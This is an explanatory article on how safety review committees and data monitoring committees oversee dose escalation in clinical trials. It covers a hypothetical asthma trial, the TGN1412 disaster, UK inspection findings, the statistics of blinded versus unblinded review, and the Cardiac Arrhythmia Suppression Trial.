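# Safety review committees and the authority to halt dose escalation

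## What dose escalation is and who watches over it

Dose escalation means giving a new drug to a few people at a low dose, checking what happened to them, and only then giving a higher dose to the next few. It happens mainly in phase 1, the first stage of testing in humans. *Trained Immunity*, a 2025 roadmap for drug development, puts the usual size of a phase 1 trial at 20 to 100 people. The participants are usually healthy, but trials of drugs expected to have harsh side effects, such as cancer chemotherapy, may enroll patients instead.

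Developers raise the dose in steps because they start with evidence only from cells and animals, and people may react differently. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes the main European guidance on first-in-human trials. Its *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) states that these trials study how people tolerate the drug, how it acts in the human body and how far the earlier findings apply to people. In early trials, a safety review committee usually decides after each step whether the results allow the next one. Most of its members work on the trial. Many larger and later trials have a data monitoring committee of outside experts, who advise the company but leave the decision to it.

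### An imaginary trial

Suppose a company has developed an asthma tablet that no one has taken yet. The company is the trial's sponsor, which means it starts the trial and is legally responsible for it. It writes a protocol, a document that sets in advance the doses, who may take part, what the staff will measure and when they must stop. It hires a clinic, where a doctor called the investigator is responsible for the trial and its participants. A larger trial would have many sites, each with its own investigator.

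The protocol provides for cohorts of eight healthy volunteers, all assigned to the same dose level. Six take the drug and two take a placebo, an identical-looking tablet with no active substance. These numbers are realistic. *Effects of Urotensin II Receptor Antagonist, GSK1440115, in Asthma* describes a first-in-human trial with nine cohorts of at least eight volunteers, at least six on the drug and at least two on placebo. Neither the volunteers nor the investigator knew who was taking which, though the sponsor did. This practice, called blinding, keeps expectations from influencing what a volunteer reports and how a doctor interprets it. Data are called unblinded if they show who received the drug and blinded if they don't.

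The first cohort is to receive 5 mg. On the first morning, only two of the eight volunteers take a tablet, one containing the drug and the other a placebo. The clinic watches them for a day and reviews their results before dosing the other six. This precaution is called sentinel dosing, and EMA expects it in every cohort unless the sponsor can give a scientific reason for omitting it. One volunteer reports a mild headache. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guideline *Clinical Safety Data Management* (1995) defines an adverse event as any untoward medical occurrence in a participant, whatever the cause, so the headache counts as one. It would be an adverse reaction only if the drug were at least a reasonably possible cause, and people on placebo get headaches too. The safety review committee, here the sponsor's physician, a clinical pharmacologist and the investigator, sees nothing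 to worry about and approves 10 mg.

In the second cohort, one volunteer develops appendicitis and goes into hospital for an operation. Another has a headache so bad that she spends the afternoon lying in a dark room, but she is well by evening. The appendicitis is *serious*, a term that describes an event's outcome: death, a threat to life, hospital admission, lasting disability or a birth defect. The headache is *severe*, which describes its intensity, but it is not serious. The FDA guideline uses a severe headache to illustrate this difference. The investigator judges that the drug did not cause the appendicitis but may well have caused the headache, so only the headache counts as an adverse reaction.

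For the committee, the headache is the more informative of the two. It does not meet any stopping rule, a criterion in the protocol that halts dosing when met, so the members must use their judgement. They also recheck the first cohort, since harm can emerge after the decision it should have informed. EMA gives the example of a trial that requires 48 hours of safety data from each person, where a significant event then occurs on day seven. No such late event has occurred here. The plan was to double the dose to 20 mg, but the protocol allows intermediate doses and the committee chooses 15 mg.

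In the third cohort, the sentinel pair do well. Then one of the other six volunteers faints, has an irregular heartbeat and spends the night in hospital, and the investigator considers the drug a possible cause. This is a serious adverse reaction, and under the protocol a single one stops dosing immediately, without waiting for the committee to meet. The committee and others then have a say in whether the trial ends or can resume in some form.

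### Two kinds of committee

Trial staff also call the body in this example a dose-escalation committee. Kosov, Kloss and Bradley point out in *Beyond the IDMC* (2026) that it has no widely accepted definition. They work for PSI, a contract research organisation (a company that runs trials for sponsors). They propose defining it as representatives of the sponsor and of the investigators, plus independent members "as appropriate", who review safety data during an early-phase trial to protect participants and "guide decisions on dose escalation and cohort progression".

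Two phrases in this proposal are imprecise. "As appropriate" allows a committee to have no outside members, although Kosov and colleagues would ideally include one or two, because investigators who judge their own trial may be biased. "Guide decisions" sounds like advice, yet the same article describes the committee's decisions as typically final and ready to carry out immediately. The second description better explains how this committee differs from the other kind.

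A data monitoring committee, also called a data and safety monitoring board (DSMB) or independent data monitoring committee (IDMC), has firmer definitions. The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) describes a group with relevant expertise that regularly reviews the accumulating data from one or more trials and advises the sponsor whether to continue, modify or stop. The sponsor establishes the committee, but the members should be independent of the sponsor and have no part in running the trial. The sponsor makes the final decision on whether to discontinue. ACRP's *Independent Data Monitoring Committee (IDMC)*, a glossary entry from an association of clinical research professionals, quotes a similar definition from ICH E6(R3), the international standard for conducting trials. That standard took effect in the EU in July 2025.

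The following table condenses the comparison that Kosov and colleagues draw.

| | Safety review committee | Data monitoring committee |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Investigators and sponsor staff, sometimes with an outsider | Independent experts |
| Usual trials | Phase 1 and early phase 2 | Late phase 2 and phase 3 |
| Meetings | After a cohort or dose step, with periodic reviews in addition | At intervals, such as quarterly, or after a set number of events |
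| Material | Detailed records of individual participants | Cumulative safety and efficacy results for groups |
| Outcome | A decision on the dose or cohort | A recommendation to the sponsor |

Insiders have practical advantages in an early trial, because investigators see volunteers' symptoms firsthand and a committee drawn from the trial's own staff can meet quickly. A phase 1 trial may also be too small and too short for an outside committee to help much. In its 2006 guidance, the FDA considered data monitoring committees generally unnecessary in early development. In its 2024 draft guidance, the agency notes that sponsors now use them in some early trials in serious diseases, and suggests pausing before dose escalation to give such a committee time to evaluate the data.

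Practice does not always follow the table. *Multifunctional IgG/IgM antibodies and cellular cytotoxicity* describes a first-in-human trial of a malaria vaccine at Heidelberg University Hospital in which an independent board supervised any increase in dose. The cancer trial in *A phase II clinical trial of 6-mercaptopurine (6MP) and methotrexate* had both an independent oversight committee and an "internal" safety committee that included an independent oncologist. A committee's charter, the document that sets its members, powers, data and procedures, is therefore a much better guide to what it can do than its name.

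### Others with a say

An ethics committee has to approve a trial before it starts. In the United States this is an institutional review board. It assesses whether the plan minimises the risks to participants, and whether the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and the knowledge the trial may produce. It keeps that responsibility while the trial runs, but it has less information than a data monitoring committee because, as the FDA notes, it will generally see only blinded data. A trial at many hospitals may also have several ethics committees, each responsible for the participants at one site, but only one data monitoring committee for the whole trial.

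The regulator also reviews the plan in advance and can intervene later. This is the FDA in the United States and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) in Britain. Sponsors must report adverse reactions that are both serious and unexpected to the regulator. Under the 1995 guideline, they have seven days to give a first notice if the reaction is fatal or life-threatening and fifteen days if it is not.

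Investigators are closest to the participants. They have what the FDA calls "front-line responsibility" for spotting possible adverse effects, adjusting the treatment and reporting to the sponsor. If a participant falls ill and their care depends on knowing what they took, the EMA allows the investigator to break the blind for that person without involving the sponsor. Everything a committee later reads about an event starts with the investigator's record, which includes the first opinion on whether the drug caused it.

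### Where the committees came from

Data monitoring committees date back to at least the early 1960s. They began in large American trials sponsored by government agencies, which mainly tested whether a treatment prevented deaths or major illness such as heart attacks. In 1967 the Greenberg Report, written by outside advisers to the US National Institutes of Health, proposed a formal committee to review the data as a trial progressed. According to the FDA, the advisers reasoned that somebody had to look at the interim results to keep participants safe, and that people closely involved in designing and running a trial might not be fully objective about them. The committees became common in industry trials only from the 1990s. US regulations still require them only for emergency research without the usual informed consent.

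The European rules on early trials have a more abrupt origin in the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody that directly stimulates T cells, which are part of the immune system. Eight healthy men took part on 13 March 2006; six received the drug and two received saline. Parexel, a contract research organisation, ran the trial for the sponsor, TeGenero, in a unit it leased at Northwick Park Hospital in London. The dose was 500 times smaller than the one that had appeared safe in animals (Attarwala, 2010, *TGN1412*).

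The dose was far too high. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006), written by the doctors who took over the men's care, describes a severe inflammatory reaction that began within 90 minutes. The men first had headaches, shivering and back pain, then falling blood pressure and a high fever. Within 12 to 16 hours they were critically ill, with failing lungs and kidneys. All six survived, one after 21 days in intensive care.

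The trial was set up as a dose escalation, and TeGenero planned to enrol 32 volunteers in groups of eight, according to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007). The first man received the drug at 08:00 and the sixth at 09:00. The earliest headache came 50 minutes after an infusion, so nearly all of them had been dosed before anyone could have reported a symptom. A safety review committee decides between cohorts, so it would have had nothing to review until the whole first cohort had been exposed.

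Two outside bodies, the MHRA and an ethics committee, had reviewed the plan beforehand. The Royal Statistical Society found that the MHRA's medical assessor had not questioned the interval between volunteers, and that the ethics committee had not questioned the dosing of eight people within two hours. Both knew that a dangerous release of cytokines, the immune system's signalling molecules, was possible. An immunologist had told the ethics committee, in a letter on TeGenero's headed paper, that the risk was low. The MHRA suspended the trial the day after the dosing.

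The British government appointed a panel under Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine, which made 22 recommendations (Day, *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*, 2006). For novel and potentially riskier drugs, the panel recommended giving the first dose to only one person, then waiting long enough for a reaction to develop before dosing anyone else (*Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*, from the EU's research news service CORDIS). EMA issued its first guideline on the subject in 2007 and revised it in 2017, after a volunteer died in a 2016 trial in Rennes, France.

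Disasters of this kind are rare. RAPS (2016), the news service of a society for regulatory professionals, reported that the EMA had counted about 14,700 phase 1 trials in the EU since 2005, with 305,000 participants. About 3,100 of these were first-in-human trials. Apart from Rennes, the EMA counted one severe incident, presumably TGN1412.

The 2017 guideline covers pauses both within and between cohorts. Within a cohort, it calls for sentinel dosing, in which one participant receives the drug before the others. Even a two-hour interval after the first dose would probably have meant that one man in London, rather than six, needed intensive care. Between cohorts, EMA requires written conclusions from the safety review committee or other decision-making group before the trial can progress. The protocol must state who belongs to that group, what it may decide and how each member is connected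 to the sponsor.

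## How a safety review committee decides on the next dose

In the hypothetical asthma trial, the committee met once between the 10 mg and 15 mg cohorts. The protocol already specified when the committee could meet and which results it needed, leaving the members to judge what those results meant.

### Who meets, and when

In *Beyond the IDMC*, Kosov and colleagues describe a typical committee. The sponsor sends a drug safety specialist and its medical monitor, the doctor who follows safety across the whole trial. The clinics send investigators. A statistician may advise but should not take part in the decision. Traditionally, the investigator from every site that has enrolled a participant gets a seat. Early meetings may therefore include only one or two investigators' opinions, while a large trial may have too many investigators to gather at short notice. For trials with more than ten sites,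 Kosov and colleagues recommend choosing the investigators in advance.

The EMA asks sponsors to consider adding independent experts who are "(at least) external to the study". That seems a low minimum, since a sponsor's employee who works on a different drug would meet it.

The committee usually meets once the last participant in a cohort completes an observation period. In a common design that treats patients in groups of three, this period typically ends 21 to 28 days after the third patient receives the drug. A serious toxicity can prompt an earlier meeting. Kosov and colleagues recommend that the committee review the data by teleconference within 72 hours of the data being ready. They also recommend a wider review of all cohorts every three to six months.

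The protocol must state the interval between cohorts. It can allow the committee extra time if new data make it necessary. But EMA always requires a substantial amendment to shorten the review, so the sponsor needs approval from the regulator or ethics committee before it can start the next cohort early.

Some participants will drop out before the meeting. Under the EMA guideline, a participant is "evaluable" after completing every visit planned before the decision. If the sponsor expects dropouts, the protocol must set a minimum number of evaluable participants. In a trial with a placebo, this minimum has to be chosen carefully because it can include people who took the placebo. If the asthma protocol required six evaluable volunteers out of eight, the committee could meet with only four who had taken the drug.

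The committee should also look at data from people who left early after receiving at least one dose. Some may have left because the drug made them ill, and reviewing only those who finished would then make the dose look safer than it was. If the protocol sets no minimum, UK inspectors expect the committee to have all the data from everyone in the cohort, according to MHRA's *Dose Escalation* (2018), a blog post by the inspector Jennifer Martin.

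### What the members read

The meeting package lists each participant's adverse events, laboratory results, vital signs and electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. It also contains narratives of individual cases. For the volunteer with the severe headache, the narrative would cover when she took the tablet, when the pain began, what other medicines she had taken, how her blood pressure changed and why the investigator suspected the drug. Kosov and colleagues suggest that the members discuss every participant separately when a cohort has three people.

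Graphs help reveal slow changes. EMA advises comparing results with each person's own starting values as well as with normal limits. A liver enzyme, for example, can double without leaving the normal range. Data from earlier cohorts belong in the package too, so the asthma committee could see the mild headache at 5 mg next to the severe one at 10 mg.

Most packages also report drug levels, the concentrations measured in each participant's blood. These matter because doubling a dose can more than double the concentration. EMA generally expects the protocol to set a maximum exposure, and the committee should compare this limit with the highest individual result, not the average. Suppose the limit is 100 units and the six volunteers on the drug reach 50, 55, 60, 60, 65 and 110. Their average is about 67, well below the limit, but one volunteer has exceeded it.

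The committee can sometimes approve the next dose with incomplete data on drug levels, or without measurements of the drug's effect on its target in the body. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) does not allow it to decide before the safety data are available.

### Checking the data

Members rarely see the clinic's original notes. A nurse or doctor records an event in them, someone copies it into the trial database, and the sponsor or a contractor produces listings from the database for the committee. An event can be left out at any of these steps. The main safeguard is source data verification, in which someone compares the database with the original notes.

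Checking trial data takes time, and the committee wants to meet quickly. Kosov and colleagues accept that data from an ongoing trial may be less complete and less thoroughly verified than data from a finished one. British authorities are stricter. The UK's Health Research Authority asks sponsors of phase 1 dose-escalation trials to confirm that they will verify 100% of the source documents behind these decisions. A post from the MHRA, the UK medicines regulator, allows some exceptions, such as for patients who have exhausted every conventional treatment and cannot wait. The sponsor must then describe the reduced checking in the protocol, so that the regulator can see it before the trial starts.

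### The decision and its delivery

The committee has more choices than raising the dose or stopping. The table shows what each choice would mean in the asthma trial, where the original plan was to raise the dose from 10 mg to 20 mg.

| Decision | What it could mean after the 10 mg cohort |
|---|---|
| Escalate | Give the next cohort 20 mg, as planned |
| Take a smaller step | Give the next cohort 15 mg |
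| Repeat | Give a new cohort 10 mg |
| Expand | Add volunteers to the existing 10 mg cohort |
| Go down | Give the next cohort 7.5 mg |
| Pause | Dose nobody until further results arrive |
| Stop | End dosing for good |

Repeating a dose or expanding the cohort makes sense when a result is ambiguous. One severe headache among six people on the drug could be a coincidence, and giving a few more people the same dose would help show whether the drug caused it. But the EMA does not let a committee repeat a dose that has met a rule for stopping escalation. The committee may then add a cohort only at a lower or intermediate dose, and only if the protocol provides for it. The committee should also consider whether the trial needs other changes, such as more frequent heart monitoring or longer follow-up.

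Agreeing to a dose escalation can have legal consequences for the investigator. Under the European rules that Britain adopted, a qualified doctor is always responsible for medical decisions about participants. Martin therefore argues in the MHRA post that investigators need to see the data behind an escalation. British law offers a defence to someone who took all reasonable precautions. She thinks that if a participant were harmed, an investigator who had not made sure the data were complete and accurate could not use this defence and could be prosecuted.

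EMA requires a written conclusion that includes a record of the quality checks. UK inspectors also expect minutes and a copy of the data the members used, so that someone can later reconstruct the decision. Before the next dosing, the sponsor must send the decision to everyone who needs it, including the clinic staff and the pharmacy that prepares the doses.

### Two real arrangements

The AUTO3 trial had an internal committee for routine decisions and an independent one for emergencies. *CAR T cells with dual targeting of CD19 and CD22* (Cordoba, Onuoha and colleagues, 2021) reports on 15 children and teenagers with leukaemia in three British hospitals. The patients received CAR T cells, their own immune cells altered in a laboratory to attack the cancer. The sponsor, Autolus, planned dose levels of 1, 3, 5 and 10 million cells per kilogram of body weight.

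The internal committee consisted of the principal investigators and Autolus staff. It was scheduled to meet two weeks after the first patient in each cohort received the cells, and again when the third patient had completed 30 days of observation. Each cohort could include up to six patients, and at least three had to complete the 30 days before the committee could declare a dose safe. The independent committee, two doctors and a statistician, was to meet only if the trial reached a safety stopping criterion, so outsiders had no regular part in raising the dose.

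In general, the protocol counted a severe event outside the blood as dose-limiting only if the cells were probably or definitely responsible. That made the judgement about cause important for the first patient, who developed encephalopathy, a disorder of brain function, after receiving 0.3 million cells per kilogram and did not receive the rest of his dose. Cordoba and colleagues think earlier chemotherapy probably caused the encephalopathy, because he had neurological symptoms before the infusion and his brain scan fitted that explanation. A life-threatening event could also count as dose-limiting if the internal committee thought it called for a lower dose or another change.

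The trial recorded no dose-limiting toxicity at doses up to 5 million cells per kilogram. It did not test 10 million because the cells did not survive long in the body and higher doses did not seem to help. A decision against a higher dose can therefore be unrelated to harm. The results also cannot show how well the two committees would have handled a dose-limiting toxicity, since none occurred.

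ACUMEN, a trial in newborn babies, involves outsiders at every step. *Acute High Dose Melatonin for Encephalopathy of the Newborn (ACUMEN) Study* (Pang, Macneil and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for 60 babies whose brains were short of oxygen around birth. Doctors already treat these babies with cooling, but more than half die or develop impairments. The trial adds melatonin dissolved in alcohol, so the investigators must watch for harm from both substances in babies who are already very ill.

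The first baby at each dose is a sentinel, and no other baby may receive that dose until the data monitoring committee has reviewed the results. The committee reviews the data again after the third baby. Each review must wait until 100 hours after the baby's last infusion. Treatment takes about three days, so a review can begin only about a week after the first infusion. Before each review, staff visit the hospital and check all the data against the original records.

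After the third baby, the data monitoring committee can recommend a higher dose, three more babies at the same dose, a lower dose or an end to the trial. A separate steering committee, also independent, makes the decision, but only the data monitoring committee can see individual babies' data. If the two committees disagree, they meet to try to agree, and if that fails they must seek the MHRA's advice.

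The committees in ACUMEN also consider forecasts. A pharmacologist predicts the blood levels of melatonin and alcohol at the next dose, and the trial will not open a dose if the forecast breaks the limits. A statistician estimates the risk of a dose-limiting event, defined as a severe or serious event that the baby's doctors attribute to the drug. The method is known as Bayesian escalation with overdose control. It starts with a curve that links each dose to the probability of such an event, and updates the curve as results come in. The maximum tolerated dose is the one at which this probability reaches 33%. Because nobody knows exactly where that dose lies, the method limits the chance of overshooting it:

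P(next dose > maximum tolerated dose, given the data so far) ≤ 0.25

Pang and colleagues tested the method on three invented situations, with 1,000 simulated trials of 24 babies for each. When the third of four doses was the true maximum, the method recommended that dose in 48% of the trials, the second dose in 50%, and never the fourth. When the fourth dose was the true maximum, the method recommended it in only 3% of the trials and usually recommended the third. The method rarely recommends too high a dose but often recommends one that is too low, which could matter if the babies need the higher dose to benefit. The committee members also consider all the other safety data, so they do not have to rely on the method alone.

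Recruitment can continue while the committees deliberate. From the second dose level onwards, if the first three babies have had no dose-limiting event, the data monitoring committee can allow up to three more at the current dose. An online system assigns each baby's dose, and the sponsor can use it to block further dosing at every hospital, so carrying out a decision depends less on someone reading an email in time. The paper describes the trial's plan and gives no results.

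### What UK inspectors found

Some trials have fallen well short of these procedures. In the 2018 post, Martin reported that she and other MHRA inspectors had found trials with no written procedure for dose escalation. In others, the committee's listings omitted adverse events recorded in the clinic's notes, some of them serious. Some listings gave no severity or cause for an event, or lacked important laboratory results and ECGs. Some committees did not receive the drug levels that the protocol required them to review.

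Martin wrote that in some cases the committee missed a stopping criterion and the dose went up when it should not have, and that in the others there was a significant potential for this to happen. She did not say how often the failure occurred or whether anyone came to harm. She warned that harm from a new drug can go unnoticed in very ill patients because their disease may mask it.

She attributes this partly to the switch from paper to electronic forms. A monitor usually compared paper forms with the original notes before collecting them, so the data had been checked once, even though sponsors called them "dirty" until they had finished cleaning the database. Electronic forms reach the sponsor sooner, often before anyone has checked them, but many written procedures still allowed committees to use "dirty" data. In one such case, neither the regulator nor the ethics committee had seen the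 document that permitted it.

Trials have also spread across more sites. An investigator who ran a whole trial in one clinic knew every volunteer and controlled all the data. When a trial has several sites, only the sponsor or its contractor can verify all the data. Outside laboratories supply some of the data and may not know that a dosing decision depends on it.

Later inspections found similar problems. MHRA's *GCP Inspections Metrics Report* (2021), which covers the year to March 2019, describes a contract research organisation that could not show which data a dose-escalation committee had used. Inspectors could not reconstruct the decisions in one trial. They also criticised the organisation for relying too heavily on the sponsor, which drove the decisions and then told the investigators the outcome. They graded this finding critical, their most serious category.

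The following year's critical finding came from a phase 1 unit that the MHRA had accredited. The accreditation scheme dates from 2008, after the TGN1412 disaster, and is meant for units that exceed the basic legal requirements. According to the MHRA's *GCP Inspections Metrics Report* (2023), committees in three first-in-human trials had received drug levels from failed laboratory runs. Only one of the trials had a record that the principal investigator or a delegate knew about the failures. At several meetings, nobody made the problem clear to those attending, although the study's medical monitor and a drug-level specialist knew about it. The inspectors concluded that the failed runs would not have changed the decisions, but they still considered the finding critical because releasing such data for dose-escalation decisions had significant potential to affect participants' safety.

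These reports cannot show how common such failures are. The agency inspected only four phase 1 units in the year to March 2020, and it chose this one because of concerns from a related inspection. The year before, it reported on six units and made no critical findings.

A sound decision can also fail to reach the clinic. In one case in the 2021 report, the MHRA had told a sponsor, orally and in writing, not to dose patients until it had submitted a risk assessment. Neither the sponsor nor its contractor told the investigator, who dosed a patient. The investigator later told inspectors that they might have acted differently had they known. In another trial, faulty dose-allocation software gave several participants too much of the drug. One participant died, and the sponsor could not establish whether the overdose was the cause. A committee's decision to raise a dose depends on the same communication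 between sponsor, contractor and investigator, and often on the same kind of software, though neither case involved such a decision.

The MHRA's current *Phase I Accreditation Scheme Requirements* (2025) address several of these weaknesses. A unit must assess the sponsor's dose-escalation proposals and stopping criteria for itself, and must have a written procedure for dose escalation with quality checks. If the sponsor handles the data for these decisions, it should work to a similar standard. The scheme remains voluntary, though ethics committees take a unit's lack of accreditation into account. Every drug trial in Britain also needs the MHRA's authorisation. In *Common issues*, guidance updated in January 2026, the agency reports that it often objects to applications because they lack information on precautions such as stopping criteria for dose escalation.

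## What blinded and unblinded data can show a committee

In a trial with a placebo, a committee can have complete and accurate records and still not know whether the people who fell ill took the drug. In the imaginary asthma trial, one volunteer's severe headache led the committee to choose 15 mg for the next cohort instead of 20 mg. Two of the eight people in her cohort had taken a placebo. If the committee was blinded, it could not tell whether she was one of those two.

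### Levels of blinding

A committee can have more or less access to the treatment codes, which record who received what. The table shows what the asthma committee would learn about the headache at each level of access.

| Level | What the members see | What they learn about the headache |
|---|---|---|
| Blinded listings | Each participant's events and results, without the treatment | Who had it, when, and how bad it was |
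| Pooled totals | The number of events in the whole cohort or trial | One person in eight had a severe headache |
| Coded arms | Separate results for "group A" and "group B" | Which group she was in, but not what the group took |
| One unblinded statistician | Summaries from a statistician who knows the codes | Only what the statistician may disclose |
| One participant unblinded | That person's treatment | Whether she took the drug |
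| Cohort unblinded | Everyone's treatment | How the drug and placebo groups compare |

Coded arms hide the treatment only if the groups are of similar size. In the asthma cohort, members would see six people in one group and two in the other, and would know which was which. Coding suits larger trials with equal groups, such as the one described by Lindstedt, Silverborn and colleagues (2023) in *Design and Rationale of Cytokine Filtration in Lung Transplantation (GLUSorb)*, which planned to test a blood filter in half of 116 lung transplant patients. The statisticians would first analyse the results as "group A" and "group B". The monitoring board would also work blinded, but could ask to see the treatments if it had a safety concern. It would probably need to, because it could end the trial over too many adverse events in the filter group, and it could not count those without knowing which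 group had the filter.

Drug levels can also reveal which treatment a participant received, since someone with none of the drug in their blood has probably taken the placebo. A blinded committee therefore cannot see each participant's drug levels, but it needs the highest individual level to check the exposure limit. An unblinded statistician can report that level without identifying the participant.

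### Six on the drug and two on placebo

Suppose the drug multiplies the risk of some uncommon event by r. If each volunteer on placebo has one unit of risk, each volunteer on the drug has r units. The cohort has 6r + 2 units in total, and 6r of them belong to people on the drug. When one volunteer has the event, the chance that this person took the drug is therefore:

6r / (6r + 2)

If the drug has no effect, r is 1 and the chance that the affected person took the drug is 75%. If the drug makes the event five times as likely, the chance is 94%. The person probably took the drug in both cases, because most of the cohort did.

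If two of the eight volunteers are affected, they could be any of 28 pairs: 15 with both on the drug, 12 with one on each treatment, and one with both on placebo. If the drug doesn't affect the risk, every pair is equally likely, so the chance that both took the drug is 15/28, or 54%. If the drug raises the risk, the chance becomes 15r² / (15r² + 12r + 1).

| Effect of the drug on risk | One affected: chance that person took the drug | Two affected: chance both took the drug |
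|---|---|---|
| None (r = 1) | 75% | 54% |
| Doubles it (r = 2) | 86% | 71% |
| Multiplies it by five (r = 5) | 94% | 86% |

These figures show that unblinding a single event may add little. Suppose a committee member has read the blinded record of the headache and thinks it equally likely that the drug has no effect on headaches and that it makes them five times as likely. If she learns that the volunteer took the drug, her estimate of the probability that it is harmful rises from 50% to only 56%. If she learns that the volunteer took the placebo, her estimate falls to 20%, and she knows that the drug did not cause this headache. In that case, the committee would have had little reason to choose 15 mg over 20 mg.

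Two severe headaches, both in people on the drug, would raise her estimate to 62%. Adding more cohorts helps only slowly. After five cohorts, 30 people have taken the drug and 10 the placebo. If six of the 40 had severe headaches and all six were on the drug, that could still easily be chance, because a harmless drug would produce the same split 15% of the time.

Sentinel dosing changes the odds that a given volunteer is on the drug. In the sentinel pair, one person receives the drug and the other placebo, so five of the remaining six receive the drug. The volunteer who fainted in the 15 mg cohort was one of those six, so even if the drug had no effect on fainting, there was an 83% chance that this person had taken it.

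Committees also consider what kind of harm occurred and when. In the TGN1412 trial, all six men on the drug became critically ill and neither of the two on saline did. If the drug had been harmless and six of the eight men had fallen ill anyway, there would have been a 1 in 28 chance that all six were in the drug group. But healthy men almost never develop both lung and kidney failure within hours of an infusion, so even a blinded listing would have shown that the drug was dangerous. Unblinding matters more for headaches, nausea and small changes in blood tests, which people on placebo often have too.

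### Which kind of review early trials use

Experienced trial staff disagree about whether safety review committees are normally unblinded. In *Beyond the IDMC*, Kosov and colleagues describe them as unblinded, meaning that the members, including the investigators, know which treatment each participant received.

*Low-dose interleukin-2 in patients with stable ischaemic heart disease* (Zhao, Kostapanos and colleagues, 2018) describes an almost opposite arrangement. The trial, LILACS, tested interleukin-2, a protein that regulates immune cells, in patients with heart disease. Doctors normally avoid the drug in people with severe heart disease, so the trial needed close safety monitoring. Each group had three patients on the drug and two on placebo in the first part, and six on the drug and two on placebo in the second, as in the asthma trial.

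After each group of participants, a trial management group would choose the next dose. It consisted of the chief investigator, a research physician or scientist, a nurse, a coordinator and a statistician. Only the statistician would know who had received which treatment, and would show the others combined results that did not reveal this. Zhao and colleagues call this consistent with "the commercial standard" for such trials in industry.

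The people running LILACS made the routine decisions from blinded data, but an independent data monitoring committee would review unblinded data when more was at stake. The committee would meet between the trial's two parts to decide whether the second could begin. It would also meet if two patients in the same group had a serious or severe reaction or met certain other criteria, such as a dangerous heart rhythm.

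The disagreement may partly reflect different kinds of trial. Kosov and colleagues draw heavily on cancer trials that treat patients in groups of three. These trials usually have no placebo, so there are no treatment assignments to blind. Neither paper reports how many committees work in each way, so both descriptions of normal practice rest on the authors' experience.

### Open and closed sessions

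A data monitoring committee usually divides its meetings so that the people running the trial do not learn the unblinded results. Sponsor staff and investigators can attend the open session to discuss matters such as recruitment and missing data. In the closed session, the committee compares the results by treatment. DeMets, Pocock and Julian (1999), who reviewed trials in which a treatment appeared harmful, reserve this session for committee members. In LILACS, the chief investigator would report on the trial's progress in the open session, and the unblinded statistician would supply the data for the closed session.

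Kosov and colleagues use "open session" in a different sense, to mean a safety review committee meeting in which every member sees the treatment assignments. A charter should therefore specify who attends each session and which data they see.

### Arguments for blinded and unblinded review

The main argument for blinded review is that it protects judgements about cause from bias. An investigator who knows that a volunteer took the drug may be quicker to blame it for a headache, and one who knows that the volunteer took a placebo may take less care over the details. These judgements matter because many trials count an event towards a stopping rule only if a doctor thinks the drug may have caused it.

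A committee can reduce this bias by asking investigators to record their opinion before anyone reveals the treatment. That protects their judgement of the first event, but not of later events in the same people. If the investigators sit on the committee and see the codes for a whole cohort, they will know each person's treatment at every later visit.

Blinding also keeps the trial's results usable. Investigators who know who is receiving the drug may question those people more closely about side effects, and the final comparison will then partly reflect the extra questions. This bias usually does more damage in a large trial meant to show that a drug works than in a small one meant to find a tolerable dose. A committee of outsiders can largely avoid it by not sharing what it learns in closed session.

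Unblinded review can reveal harm sooner. Suppose 10% of people on placebo get headaches and the drug raises the rate to 30%. In cohorts with six people on the drug and two on placebo, the pooled rate would be about 25%, which members could attribute to a stressful week in the clinic. With enough participants, comparing the two groups would make the difference obvious. Unblinded review can also prevent needless caution when the affected people turn out to have taken the placebo.

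Early differences between groups can mislead. DeMets and colleagues describe a trial of hormone therapy in women with heart disease. After one year, those on the hormones had 1.8 times the risk of coronary heart disease, but after four years the two groups had almost the same risk. In a trial of the heart drug atenolol, early results suggested that it increased deaths, but the full results, from 16,000 patients, showed a 15% reduction. Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. If a committee looks at the data five times and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the overall chance is nearly 19%.

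These examples are a stronger argument for patience than for blinding. Both monitoring boards saw the worrying trend and let the trial continue, so a committee can see unblinded data without overreacting.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), a large American trial sponsored by the government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, shows how coded arms can work in practice. Heart attack survivors who have extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs to suppress these beats, believing that this would prevent deaths. CAST compared three such drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, with placebo. *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, by DeMets and Friedman, describes what the monitoring board saw and did.

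In January 1988, before it had any results, the board chose to see the treatment groups only under codes, to help its members stay objective. It kept the right to unblind itself at any time.

In September 1988 the board reviewed data on 1,147 patients. There had been 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients on "Drug X" and 19 among 571 on "Drug Y". If the two groups had the same risk, a split at least this uneven would happen about once in 1,200 times. Members given only the pooled total of 22 deaths would not have seen this difference. With the coded data they could see it, but they did not know which group had received the drugs being tested, so they could not tell whether those drugs were causing deaths or preventing them.

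The board made no recommendation. The 22 deaths were only about 5% of the number expected by the end of the trial, which was meant to study long-term use. The members stayed blinded and planned to meet again in six months.

Some deaths had not yet reached the database. With these included, the September figures would have been 10 and 22, a difference that chance would produce about one time in 20. DeMets and Friedman note that if the board had stopped the trial in September, it would have been in a very awkward position once the evidence weakened. Even so, an unblinded board would have known that the 19 deaths were on the active drugs, and might have asked for the missing records at once and met again sooner. The trial continued to recruit, and had enrolled 2,309 patients by 30 March 1989, according to its *Preliminary report* (1989).

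The trial's coordinating centre, which summarised the data every month for its own monitoring, gave the warning that led the board to unblind. In late January 1989 it told the sponsor that the results had become more extreme. The sponsor saw unblinded tables on 13 February, more than two weeks before the board did, although in most trials the sponsor does not know which treatment each group receives. The board held a conference call on 2 March and learned that the excess deaths were among patients assigned to the active drugs. It asked staff to search the clinics for unreported deaths and to verify the treatment codes, because swapped codes would have made beneficial drugs look harmful.

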